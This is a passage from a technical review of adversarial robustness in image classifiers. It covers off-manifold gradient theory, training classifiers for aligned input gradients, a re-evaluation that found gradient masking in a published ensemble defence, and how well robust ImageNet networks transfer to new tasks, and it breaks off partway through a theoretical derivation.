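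Srinivas and colleagues cite a general version of this for linear models. With weight decay, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training images. If those images lie in a linear subspace, the weights do too, and the model ignores every change perpendicular to that subspace. They do not prove that robust training has this effect in deep networks, which they name as the main limitation of their account.

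Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, had proved part of it for networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent changes the hidden weights only by adding multiples of training images. If the images leave ℓ of the d dimensions unused, the weights in those dimensions stay at their random initial values. With standard initialisation and k of the m neurons active, the off-manifold part of the gradient then has a length of at least

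√( kℓ / (2md) )

with high probability. This is about 0.47 when half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused. Weight decay multiplies the leftover weights by a constant below 1 at every step, so the off-manifold gradient shrinks during training. Smaller initial weights also reduce it. Melamed and colleagues tested the second remedy in a three-layer network on MNIST digits that they had reduced to 32 dimensions. It made attacks perpendicular to the data harder and hardly affected attacks within the data's subspace.

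These results fit the argument well, but they concern flat subspaces, and the researchers describe curved manifolds as an open problem. The results also don't explain why standard image classifiers, which are commonly trained with weight decay, still have gradients that look like noise. One likely reason is that photographs vary at least slightly in every direction. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 of the 3,072 dimensions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance, but the remaining dimensions can still help to fit the labels.

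*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) develops this objection. If the classes overlap along the manifold, the optimal classifier has to depend on off-manifold directions, in which the data vary only slightly. The paper attributes adversarial vulnerability to slow training in these directions, which leaves the decision boundary too close to the data.

In a simple case, one class lies on the line x₂ = 0.1 and another on the line x₂ = −0.1. Both tangent spaces run along x₁, but only x₂ separates the classes, so a model with no off-manifold sensitivity could not classify them. The second theorem also fails here, because at a point on one line, the score of the other class points straight across the gap rather than along the line. The off-manifold account therefore requires classes that share a manifold and can be distinguished by position along it.

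### Measurements on robust networks

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues measured both kinds of sensitivity in their ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. Besides adversarial training, smoothing and a gradient penalty, they tried a penalty on how much the output changes under noise. The strength of each method ranged from almost nothing to levels that badly damaged accuracy. The measurement had three steps:

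1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. The ways in which the reconstruction can change when these numbers change give an estimate of the 128-dimensional tangent space.
2. Draw random noise and project it either onto the tangent space or onto the directions perpendicular to it.
3. Add on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length to the image, and compare how far the predicted probabilities move.

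With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As the strength of robust training increased, the off-manifold reaction fell steadily while the on-manifold reaction stayed roughly constant, until the on-manifold reaction was the larger of the two. At still higher strengths the on-manifold reaction fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The pattern was similar for all the training methods, although they differ considerably. It also supports the prediction, from the argument about penalties, that on-manifold robustness lowers accuracy.

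The reversal is a weaker result than it may appear. A gradient in a random direction would have 1 − 128/3,072, or about 96%, of its squared length off the manifold, yet a network with such a gradient would respond equally to on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of equal length. So a network can pass this test while most of its gradient points off the manifold. If the on-manifold fractions in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* are ratios of lengths, the off-manifold shares of squared length are about 0.54 for its L2-robust model and 0.90 for its standard one. Robust training lowers this share considerably but leaves roughly half of the squared length outside the estimated tangent space. Some of this may be estimation error, since an autoencoder that represents each image with 128 numbers misses some real variation.

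For perceptual alignment, the researchers used LPIPS to compare input gradients with a diffusion model's score. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the score is

( D(x, σ) − x ) / σ²

They chose σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels because these levels gave the best-looking scores, and fixed them before making the comparison. Similarity peaked at intermediate robustness on both datasets, but with publicly available robust networks for full-size ImageNet, it only rose as robustness increased.

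The three regimes that Srinivas and colleagues distinguish combine the two sets of measurements:

| Regime | Reaction to off-manifold changes | Reaction to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Low | Declining |

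They suggest that robustness benchmarks should distinguish between the two kinds of perturbation, and that training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has.

Off-manifold robustness alone does not explain the decline in the last regime. Both ratios can stay small while the whole gradient shrinks, as in the last row of the example with two inputs. The estimated tangent space has 128 dimensions, so a gradient can lie entirely within it and still contain little information about the class. The network also has to fit the classes well, which excessively robust networks no longer do.

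The comparison with the score is also limited because the researchers had no Bayes-optimal classifier and used the score as a proxy, reasoning that both gradients lie on the same data manifold. But the score of a photograph includes its background, which the optimal classifier's gradient should leave out, so even a network that matched the theory perfectly would not match the score perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the main comparison also used the sum of the logit gradients over all classes, which the classification loss does not determine. Comparing the gradient of the predicted class with a class-specific score gave a similar pattern, but the loss does not determine the gradient of a single logit either.

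In one experiment, each image contained an MNIST digit (the signal) with the letter "A" (the distractor) above or below it, a design based on the BlockMNIST images of Shah and colleagues. The researchers added noise to only the digit or only the letter. The standard network already tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater for an L2-robust network, whose gradients were also perceptually aligned. This supports the idea that robust networks ignore distractors. However, the experiment cannot show whether their gradients follow the signal manifold or the data manifold, because the letter has the same shape in every image, so changing that shape moves the image off both manifolds. A varied background unrelated to the digit would distinguish the two possibilities.

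### Later tests and rival explanations

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent measurement from research on model inversion attacks. It treats the faces that an image generator can produce as the manifold, and measures the cosine of the angle between a classifier's loss gradient and its projection onto the manifold's tangent space. A random vector would score about √(k/d) for a k-dimensional manifold in d dimensions. Networks with standard training scored only slightly higher, and the score stayed low even while the attack was raising the network's confidence in the target person.

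This agrees with the claim that standard gradients point mostly off the manifold, although it conflicts slightly with the CIFAR-10 result, in which the least robust networks did worse than a random direction would. Peng and colleagues also found that averaging the gradient over altered copies of an image improved the attacks. They attribute this to the cancelling of off-manifold noise, which would help explain why SmoothGrad's maps are clearer. Their measurements of standard networks do not show whether adversarial training produces the alignment. Zaher and colleagues cite the theory as a reason to measure distances between images with a robust network, but they do not test it either.

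*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different geometry for datasets with too few examples to trace out a manifold. The paper proves that when the size of the gradients and offsets is limited, the classifier with the lowest training loss has gradients that are multiples of the training image. Near a training image x, a two-class model behaves like ⟨w, x⟩ + b, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖. If |b| / ‖w‖ cannot exceed a fixed value, this distance is greatest when w points along x. The classifier with the lowest training loss is therefore also the most robust in this local sense.

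In their experiments, the gradient's alignment with the image increased with network size and decreased when data augmentation made the dataset denser. Like Etmann and colleagues' earlier result, this could explain why a gradient resembles the image. It does not explain how following the gradient adds features of another class, since adding a multiple of the image to itself only changes its contrast.

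Lunk and colleagues prove that, among equally accurate classifiers, training favours those with small gradients. Their theorem does not assume a data manifold. The off-manifold argument applies a similar principle to a special case, in which the model can lose its sensitivity in certain directions without becoming less accurate. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and evidence that robust training removes unnecessary sensitivity supports both.

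Off-manifold robustness explains readable gradients at natural images better than it explains image generation. Both theorems describe the gradient at points on the manifold. Generation often starts from a random seed far from the manifold and needs a gradient that points towards it, which a model that ignored all off-manifold changes would not provide. Robustness near photographs is also weak evidence about a network's behaviour elsewhere, since *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* finds that even the most robust networks confidently assign classes to inputs that vary in far more dimensions than natural images do. Explaining generation also requires an account of how the gradient behaves between the seed and the manifold.

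## Whether training for aligned gradients makes a classifier robust

Robust training produces aligned gradients, but this doesn't show that aligned gradients make a classifier robust. Both could result from removing unnecessary sensitivity, and comparing trained networks can't rule that out. To test this, researchers have trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without using adversarial examples, then attacked them. These classifiers were far more robust than standard ones, so the direction of the gradient probably matters. It is less clear that the gradient has to be meaningful to people, and one classifier with interpretable gradients had little robustness.

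### A loss for the direction of the gradient

Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on unmodified images to minimise

L(x, y) + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos( ∇fₜ(x), g(x, t) ) ]

Here L is the usual cross-entropy loss and fₜ is the logit of class t. The target gradient g(x, t) points in the direction image x should change to look more like class t. The second term is small when the logit's gradient points in the same direction as g(x, t), regardless of the length of the logit's gradient. Older methods penalize the size of the gradient instead.

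*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported that training with saliency maps can make networks more robust, and that finer maps give larger gains. But that method used the maps to imitate adversarial training, so it could not isolate the effect of alignment. Ganz and colleagues also decided against copying the gradients of an existing robust network, because adversarial training would already have shaped those gradients.

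No dataset contains true target gradients, so they tried four substitutes. Three have the form g(x, t) = rₜ − x, which points from the image towards a representative rₜ of the target class. The representative was an arbitrary training image, the mean of the class or the image's nearest neighbour among a sample from the class. The fourth came from a diffusion model trained on the same dataset:

g(x, t) = ∇ log p(xₛ | t) − ∇ log p(xₛ)

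where xₛ is a noisy copy of x. This difference is the gradient that an ideal classifier would supply in classifier guidance. With very little noise the two scores are almost identical, and with too much the result has little to do with the image, so the researchers used an intermediate level. They then treated the gradient for the noisy image as a target for the clean one, which is only an approximation.

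### Results on small images

The trained networks passed the usual visual test. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Unmodified images | L2, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
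| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| L2 adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training with diffusion targets came within about five points of adversarial training against L2 attacks, but fell well short of it against L-infinity attacks. It also reduced accuracy on unmodified images more than adversarial training did.

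Surprisingly, one arbitrary picture per class worked about as well as the class mean. If a logit's gradient pointed towards the same picture at every input, the logit could depend only on the distance to that picture. A network that met this target perfectly would classify an image by its distances to ten pictures, a very crude rule. This may explain why the simple targets worked best with a small weight (λ = 0.2, compared with 1.5 for the diffusion targets). It also suggests that some of the robustness comes from making the classifier simpler.

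The comparison with adversarial training came out differently for other networks and datasets. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unmodified images, under L2 attack and under L-infinity attack. The attack limits are the same as above, except that the L-infinity limit for STL is 4/255.

| Network and dataset | Diffusion targets | L2 adversarial training | L-infinity adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
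| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.8 / 61.0 / 22.1 | 72.8 / 43.0 / 8.1 | 62.2 / 42.8 / 24.6 |
| ResNet-18, STL | 74.8 / 66.0 / 43.5 | 55.0 / 46.0 / 23.3 | 54.9 / 46.3 / 28.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.9 / 29.3 / 8.2 | 58.1 / 30.5 / 8.0 | 52.9 / 26.3 / 14.6 |

The advantages in the first two rows are large partly because adversarial training works poorly on vision transformers trained from scratch and on small datasets, and STL has only 5,000 training images. With the transformer, the diffusion targets even raised accuracy on unmodified images above the 80.5% of standard training, so they evidently helped the network learn the classes as well as resist attacks. The simple targets helped the transformer much less, with accuracy of about 14–15% under L2 attack and almost zero under L-infinity attack.

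On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, diffusion targets raised accuracy under L2 attack from 2.4% to 25.2%, but accuracy under L-infinity attack reached only 5.5%.

Ganz and colleagues also tested attacks on CIFAR-10 at twice the usual size limits. At an L2 limit of 1, the network trained with diffusion targets scored 30.4%, compared with 25.3% for the L-infinity-trained network and 18.8% for the L2-trained one. But at an L-infinity limit of 16/255, the network trained with diffusion targets scored 1.9%, compared with 8.0% for the L-infinity-trained network.

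Increasing λ made the class features in altered images clearer and the networks more robust. Adding the alignment loss to adversarial training also raised accuracy under the attack used in training, by 0.9 points for ordinary L2 adversarial training and by 2.2 points for TRADES with an L-infinity limit. The researchers trained each network only once with the loss and once without it, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

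### How direction affects the distance to the boundary

A linear model shows why a loss that ignores the length of the gradient can still increase robustness. Suppose f(x) = w·x + b has to change by Δ between two images that differ by d. If θ is the angle between the gradient w and d, then w·d = ‖w‖‖d‖ cos θ = Δ, and so

‖w‖ = Δ / (‖d‖ cos θ)

Let Δ = 10 and ‖d‖ = 10. A poorly aligned gradient with cos θ = 0.05 must have a length of 20, and one with cos θ = 0.5 must have a length of 2. An attacker who moves the image directly against the gradient can remove a margin of 5 over a distance of 5/20 = 0.25 in the first case and 5/2 = 2.5 in the second.

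In both cases, the part of the gradient along d has length 1, which is just enough to separate the two images. The perpendicular part falls from about 20 to 1.7. It doesn't help separate the images, but an attacker can exploit all of it. Multiplying the model's output by a constant would not change the distances, because the margin and the gradient would scale by the same factor.

The calculation also suggests why alignment helped more against L2 attacks. How far an L-infinity attack can lower the output depends on the L1 norm of w, which can be up to 55 times the L2 norm for a CIFAR-10 image. If the L2 norm is 2, an L2 attack of 0.5 lowers the output by 1, but an L-infinity attack of 8/255 could lower it by up to 3.5. Ganz and colleagues also suspect that the difference arises because the cosine loss is Euclidean.

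They also demonstrated the effect on two-dimensional points that all lay on a straight line. The target gradients, which ran from one data point to another, also lay along this line, so the loss penalised any sensitivity perpendicular to it. A standard network and one trained with nearest-neighbour targets both classified every unmodified test point correctly. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the standard network and to 75.5% for the one trained with targets. The standard network's decision boundary ran very close to the line of data, as the off-manifold account would predict.

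In a deep network, the link between gradient direction and robustness is weaker. The loss controls the gradient's direction only at the training images, and the output can rise and fall many times between them. Alignment at those images therefore does not guarantee robustness nearby, although it did produce some robustness in these experiments.

### Edges and gradient size on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested a much simpler target on full-size ImageNet images. They computed an edge map of each image with fixed filters and trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, to align its logit gradients with that map. They compared this with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

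0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L(x, y)‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ accounts for the scaling of the pixel values. For a small L-infinity attack, the loss rises by about ε‖∇L‖₁, so this penalty approximates adversarial training without computing any attacks. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the logarithms of the saliency map and the edge map.

| Training | Unmodified images | AutoAttack, L-infinity 4/255 | Correlation with edges |
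|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Alignment with edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 |

Aligning gradients with edges gave more than 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues consider this significant evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. But the edge-trained network was much less robust than the other two trained networks, even though its gradients correlated most with edges. The visible quality of the gradient therefore doesn't determine how robust a network is. A score based on matching edges, such as the one Wang, Luo and colleagues used to rank existing models, could be misleading for a network trained to match edges.

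The size penalty came within five points of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. It also produced equally edge-like saliency maps without any target for their appearance. A possible reason is that, in the linear model, the shortest gradient that satisfies w·d = Δ is parallel to d, so penalising the length also improves the direction.

Such a penalty could hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks instead of removing them. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and attacks transferred from the adversarially trained network were weaker than direct ones, as expected if the gradients are reliable. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients.

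The penalised network is still less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the difference seems to arise away from the natural images. On the natural images, the average L2 length of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both networks, compared with 28.7 for the standard network. As the researchers moved the images in the direction of an attack, the gradient grew faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training samples this region, whereas the penalty applies only at the natural images.

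### Smooth activation functions

Earlier researchers had found gradient penalties much less effective than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the difference to the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each neuron's input. With ReLU, the input gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Training on the input gradient requires its derivative with respect to the weights, and that derivative contains no information about the jumps. GELU and SiLU are shaped much like ReLU, but their slopes change gradually.

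To isolate the effect, the researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, replaced its ReLU functions, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version with the size penalty or with adversarial training:

| Training | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size penalty, unmodified images | 16.94% | 60.34% | 61.84% |
| Size penalty, under attack | 6.82% | 30.00% | 30.58% |
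| Adversarial training, unmodified images | 59.46% | 59.34% | 60.58% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 31.60% | 32.64% | 33.40% |

Changing the activation function added about 23 points of robust accuracy with the size penalty but only one or two with adversarial training. Earlier penalties may therefore have failed more because they were hard to optimise than because small gradients are unimportant. The choice of optimiser and a low initial learning rate also mattered.

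### What the networks learn from the targets

In the linear model, alignment increases robustness by shortening the gradient, so alignment and a smaller gradient are compatible explanations for robustness. Measuring gradient size in the networks trained only for direction would show whether the same happens in practice, but neither Ganz and colleagues nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report such measurements.

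Robustness and readable gradients could also share a cause, such as a smoother function, without either producing the other. One failed experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues supports this view. They aligned the saliency map, rather than the gradient itself, with the image's edges. A saliency map uses absolute values, so the network could match the edges with a gradient whose sign flipped from pixel to pixel. The gradients followed the outlines, but the network was not robust. The linear model explains this too, since rapid sign changes largely cancel in the product w·d and leave cos θ close to zero.

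Another weakness of the edge target is that it is the same for every class, so a network could satisfy it by adding one function to all its logits, which would not affect its predictions or robustness. The network became more robust anyway, which must be due to how it learned and not to the loss alone. The diffusion targets are harder to satisfy in this way. The gradients of an ideal classifier's log-probabilities sum to zero when weighted by the class probabilities, so no single direction can agree with all of them.

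The targets also contain information that ordinary labels do not. Each CIFAR-10 image has ten targets of 3,072 values each, or 30,720 numbers in total, compared with a single label. The diffusion model that produced the targets learned from the same images, but it may have extracted structure that a classifier misses. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that more robust CIFAR-10 classifiers have internal representations more similar to those of a diffusion model. This fits the idea that diffusion models contain information useful for robustness. But the more robust classifiers also tend to be more accurate on unmodified images and were often trained on synthetic images, so the similarity could have other causes.

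Information from outside the dataset cannot explain the whole effect. Class means and single training images come from the dataset, and fixed filters compute the edge maps from the image itself, yet all three improved robustness. The experiments still lack a test with targets that are equally smooth but meaningless to people. If such targets worked as well, perceptual meaning would not be the cause. There also appear to be no direct replications from 2025 or 2026 of the experiments by Ganz and colleagues, so the 2024 edge experiment remains the closest independent test.

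### An interpretable classifier with little robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis": if attacks on a model typically look interpretable to people, the model will also be robust. They built a classifier to support it without adversarial training:

1. Copy the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and add random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour to each copy.
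2. Enlarge the copies to the same size and give them all to one network.
3. Train a separate linear classifier on each of the network's intermediate layers.
4. Combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

The last step uses the observation that an attack on the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact. Attacks on the classifier produced recognisable features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that ensembles of three such classifiers reached robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best published result at the time.

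Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that gradient masking caused most of this apparent robustness. A defence masks its gradients when they do not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples, so gradient-based attacks fail even though such examples exist. The random changes to the input made the loss surface very spiky, and CrossMax made it even harder to search. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked a version of the model that averaged the layers' predictions, and transferred the resulting images to the full model. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack on 100 test images, for single classifiers trained with the published code.

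| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, transferred from the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can have highly aligned gradients and very little robustness. They cite ME-Net, an older defence with interpretable gradients, as a similar case. The ensemble was still more robust than a standard network, which would score close to 0%, so alignment may still contribute something. But the result refutes the hypothesis that interpretable attacks reliably indicate high robustness. Aggarwal and colleagues had already found that training with small perturbation limits gave readable gradients but little robustness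 at 8/255.

The visual test and the robustness test also involve different scales. An attack can produce a recognisable picture by making large changes over many steps, following the broad shape of the loss surface. Zhang and colleagues found that this broad shape became fairly regular once they averaged out the randomness. But robustness to small perturbations depends on how the classifier behaves very close to the image. The low-resolution copies may account for much of the interpretability, because only broad changes can affect a copy of 4 by 4 pixels.

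This case is also a reason for some caution about the robustness figures reported by Ganz and colleagues, which come mainly from AutoAttack. The risk is smaller for their networks because they use neither random inputs nor CrossMax, but Ganz and colleagues did not design attacks specifically against the alignment loss.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. Each of up to 20 rounds of the attack started from the previous round's result and measured the limit from there, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger ensemble that uses all 54 layers of the network, less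 than half of the original claim.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks within the limit should not count as failures, because they change what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes, most people picked the same classes as the model, labeling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) likewise reports that common attacks produce some images that fool people, which makes the original label a poor standard for judging the model.

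This could raise the ensemble's true robustness somewhat, but it is unlikely to restore the original figure. It would explain the whole drop on CIFAR-100 only if about 34 of the 100 test images had also changed class for human viewers. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the perturbations were interpretable.

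## How well robust representations transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on a large source dataset, often ImageNet, for a target task with less data. In fixed-feature transfer, the network stays frozen and only a new linear classifier is trained on its penultimate-layer features. In full-network transfer, training starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them on the target data. Fixed-feature transfer tests the representation more directly, because full-network training can replace features that do not suit the new task.

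Robust networks often transfer better than standard ones, even though adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy. This is surprising because Simon Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that more accurate ImageNet classifiers generally transfer better. The size of the gain, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the target images and the perturbation limit ε used in training.

### Results on twelve target datasets

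In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and two wider versions of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They trained one standard version of each architecture and nine robust versions, with L2 perturbation limits from 0.01 to 5. The 12 target datasets included general objects, textures, scenes, and fine-grained categories of birds, cars and aircraft. For each dataset, they chose the best architecture and limit using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy using another.

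With fixed features, the best robust network had a higher average accuracy than the best standard one on each of the 12 datasets. The gain was 0.06 points on textures, but accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100. The gains were much smaller with full-network transfer, where the largest was 3.0 points on CIFAR-100. In this setting, the robust networks matched the standard ones on cars and were up to 0.2 points behind on flowers and pets.

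Some of the fixed-feature gain may have little to do with robustness. On aircraft, the widest network scored 35.7% after standard training and 43.8% after training with perturbations limited to a length of 0.01. Spread over a whole image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. The narrower networks showed no similar jump, so the wide standard network may have differed in some other way. For the ResNet-50, the best of the nine robust versions beat the standard one by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. The gain was two to five points on four other datasets, and less than one point or nothing on the remaining six.

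Robust weights were also a good starting point for object detection and segmentation, where the best robust ResNet-50 outperformed the standard one on every task. But in detection on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, an older standard ResNet-50 for which developers had tuned the software's settings beat the robust model by 0.07 points in average precision.

Salman and colleagues explain the puzzle about source accuracy by treating accuracy and robustness as separate influences on transfer. They trained six other architectures with ε = 3. Among these networks, ImageNet accuracy predicted full-network transfer to CIFAR-10 with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.79 among standard networks. Source accuracy is therefore still useful for choosing between networks trained with the same ε, but it can be misleading when ε differs.

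### Why the best limit depends on the images

The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and, with fixed features, on four target datasets.

| L2 limit | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Aircraft | Birds | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 79.6% | 37.3% | 48.4% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 85.4% | 38.8% | 49.2% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 92.9% | 41.8% | 45.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 39.3% | 37.1% | 82.5% |
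| 5 | 56.1% | 94.2% | 37.7% | 31.0% | 76.7% |

At ε = 3, the robust network did worse than the standard one on nine of the 12 datasets. Engstrom and colleagues had obtained their recognisable inversions from networks trained at this same ε, so features that look meaningful to people are not always the most useful for a new task.

Salman and colleagues suspect that strong robust training removes fine details that some tasks require. Suppose two classes differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by an amount δ. A standard network can in principle separate them however small δ is, but a network that ignores every change up to ε cannot separate them if δ is smaller than ε. CIFAR images avoid this problem because they are enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across, which turns each pixel into a block of 49 and makes the same difference in brightness seven times as large in L2 distance.

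To test this idea, the researchers shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The ResNet-50 trained with ε = 3 then outperformed the standard one on every dataset. On pets it went from 8 points behind to 15 points ahead, although both networks became less accurate. This is consistent with the explanation, but shrinking also blurs the images, and robust networks may cope better with blur. Salman and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive either.

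### Few labelled images and unfamiliar tasks

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of labelled target images. They froze the early layers of each ResNet-50 and retrained the last three blocks and the classifier. Their main robust network, trained with an L2 limit of 3, classified 57.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. Each cell below gives the standard network's target accuracy, then the robust network's.

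| Labelled images | House numbers | Handwritten Japanese characters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5% / 37.9% | 34.3% / 51.8% | 48.5% / 51.9% |
| 400 | 37.3% / 62.0% | 52.5% / 71.7% | 66.8% / 71.7% |
| 3,200 | 74.3% / 85.6% | 81.4% / 89.7% | 83.8% / 87.6% |
| 25,600 | 92.2% / 94.4% | 97.0% / 97.5% | 93.9% / 94.9% |
| All | 95.3% / 96.0% | 98.1% / 98.4% | 95.4% / 95.9% |

The advantage of robust pretraining was large with a few hundred training images and almost disappeared with the full datasets. On the full datasets of house numbers and Japanese characters, a network trained from scratch outperformed both pretrained networks. All six target datasets contain small images that the researchers enlarged, so the results do not show whether robust pretraining also helps when the training data is a few detailed photographs.

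According to Terzi and colleagues, the gain from robust training grows with the distance between the source and target tasks. They trained little more than a linear classifier on the features of robust and standard ImageNet ResNet-50s. On house numbers, the robust version scored 76.9% and the standard one 50.5%. On dog breeds, where the photographs come from ImageNet itself, the robust version scored 66.3% and the standard one 88.4%.

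In these examples, the unfamiliar images are also the low-resolution ones. The same researchers' experiments with networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 separate unfamiliarity from resolution better, because all the datasets contain small images. The standard network transferred better to the similar CIFAR-10 (80.2% against 74.5%), while the robust one transferred better to house numbers (70.6% against 55.6%). Similarity between tasks therefore seems to matter even when resolution hardly differs.

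The gap on house numbers also depended on how much of the network was retrained. When Terzi and colleagues retrained all the normalisation layers as well as the classifier, the robust network scored only slightly higher than the standard one, 91.3% against 91.1%. When they retrained the full network, both reached 96.6%. With enough target data, a standard network can learn what its original features were missing.

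### Shape, coarse features and information

Several properties of robust networks could explain the gains. Utrera and colleagues emphasise their use of shape, because standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, which may vary more between datasets. They tested both kinds of network on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the shapes in ImageNet images but replaces the textures. Without retraining, the robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%.

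However, a preference for shape does not seem to be enough. Salman and colleagues also transferred networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which made them rely less on texture. Adversarially trained networks did better on every target dataset in the comparison.

A related explanation is that robust networks rely on coarse features. When Utrera and colleagues removed the highest frequencies from Caltech-101, a dataset of general objects, the robust network scored 85.3% and the standard one 80.7%. In Salman and colleagues' fixed-feature test on the original photographs, the robust ResNet-50 with the same limit scored slightly lower than the standard one (87.4% against 89.0%). The two tests used different transfer procedures, but their results are consistent with those on shrunken images.

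Terzi and colleagues explain transfer in terms of information. They point to the lower Fisher information about the input, and also estimate that a robust network's weights contain less information about the source dataset. Its features should therefore depend less on that dataset's peculiarities. Their CIFAR-10 measurements agree with this estimate, but they did not vary this information independently of robustness, so its effect on transfer remains a hypothesis.

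Utrera and colleagues also examined which training images most influenced each prediction. After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential image belonged to the same class as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. They take this as a sign that robust networks learn from similar examples, as people do. Any representation that groups the classes well could produce the same pattern, whether or not it resembles human perception.

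The type of perturbation used in pretraining also affected transfer. Single-step attacks helped almost as much as 20-step attacks, and Gaussian noise within the same L2 limit helped less but still improved on standard training. Some of the benefit therefore comes from general insensitivity to small changes, and the rest seems to require perturbations aimed at the network's weaknesses.

### When theory predicts a benefit

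Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, derive conditions under which robust pretraining helps a linear model. There are T source tasks, each with two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. An input for task t is

x = y·μₜ + noise, where μₜ = B·aₜ

The matrix B contains a small number of features that all the tasks share, including the target task, and aₜ determines how task t combines them. The learner first finds a direction β of length at most 1 for each source task, then estimates the shared features from all these directions together. Under attack, the loss for one task becomes

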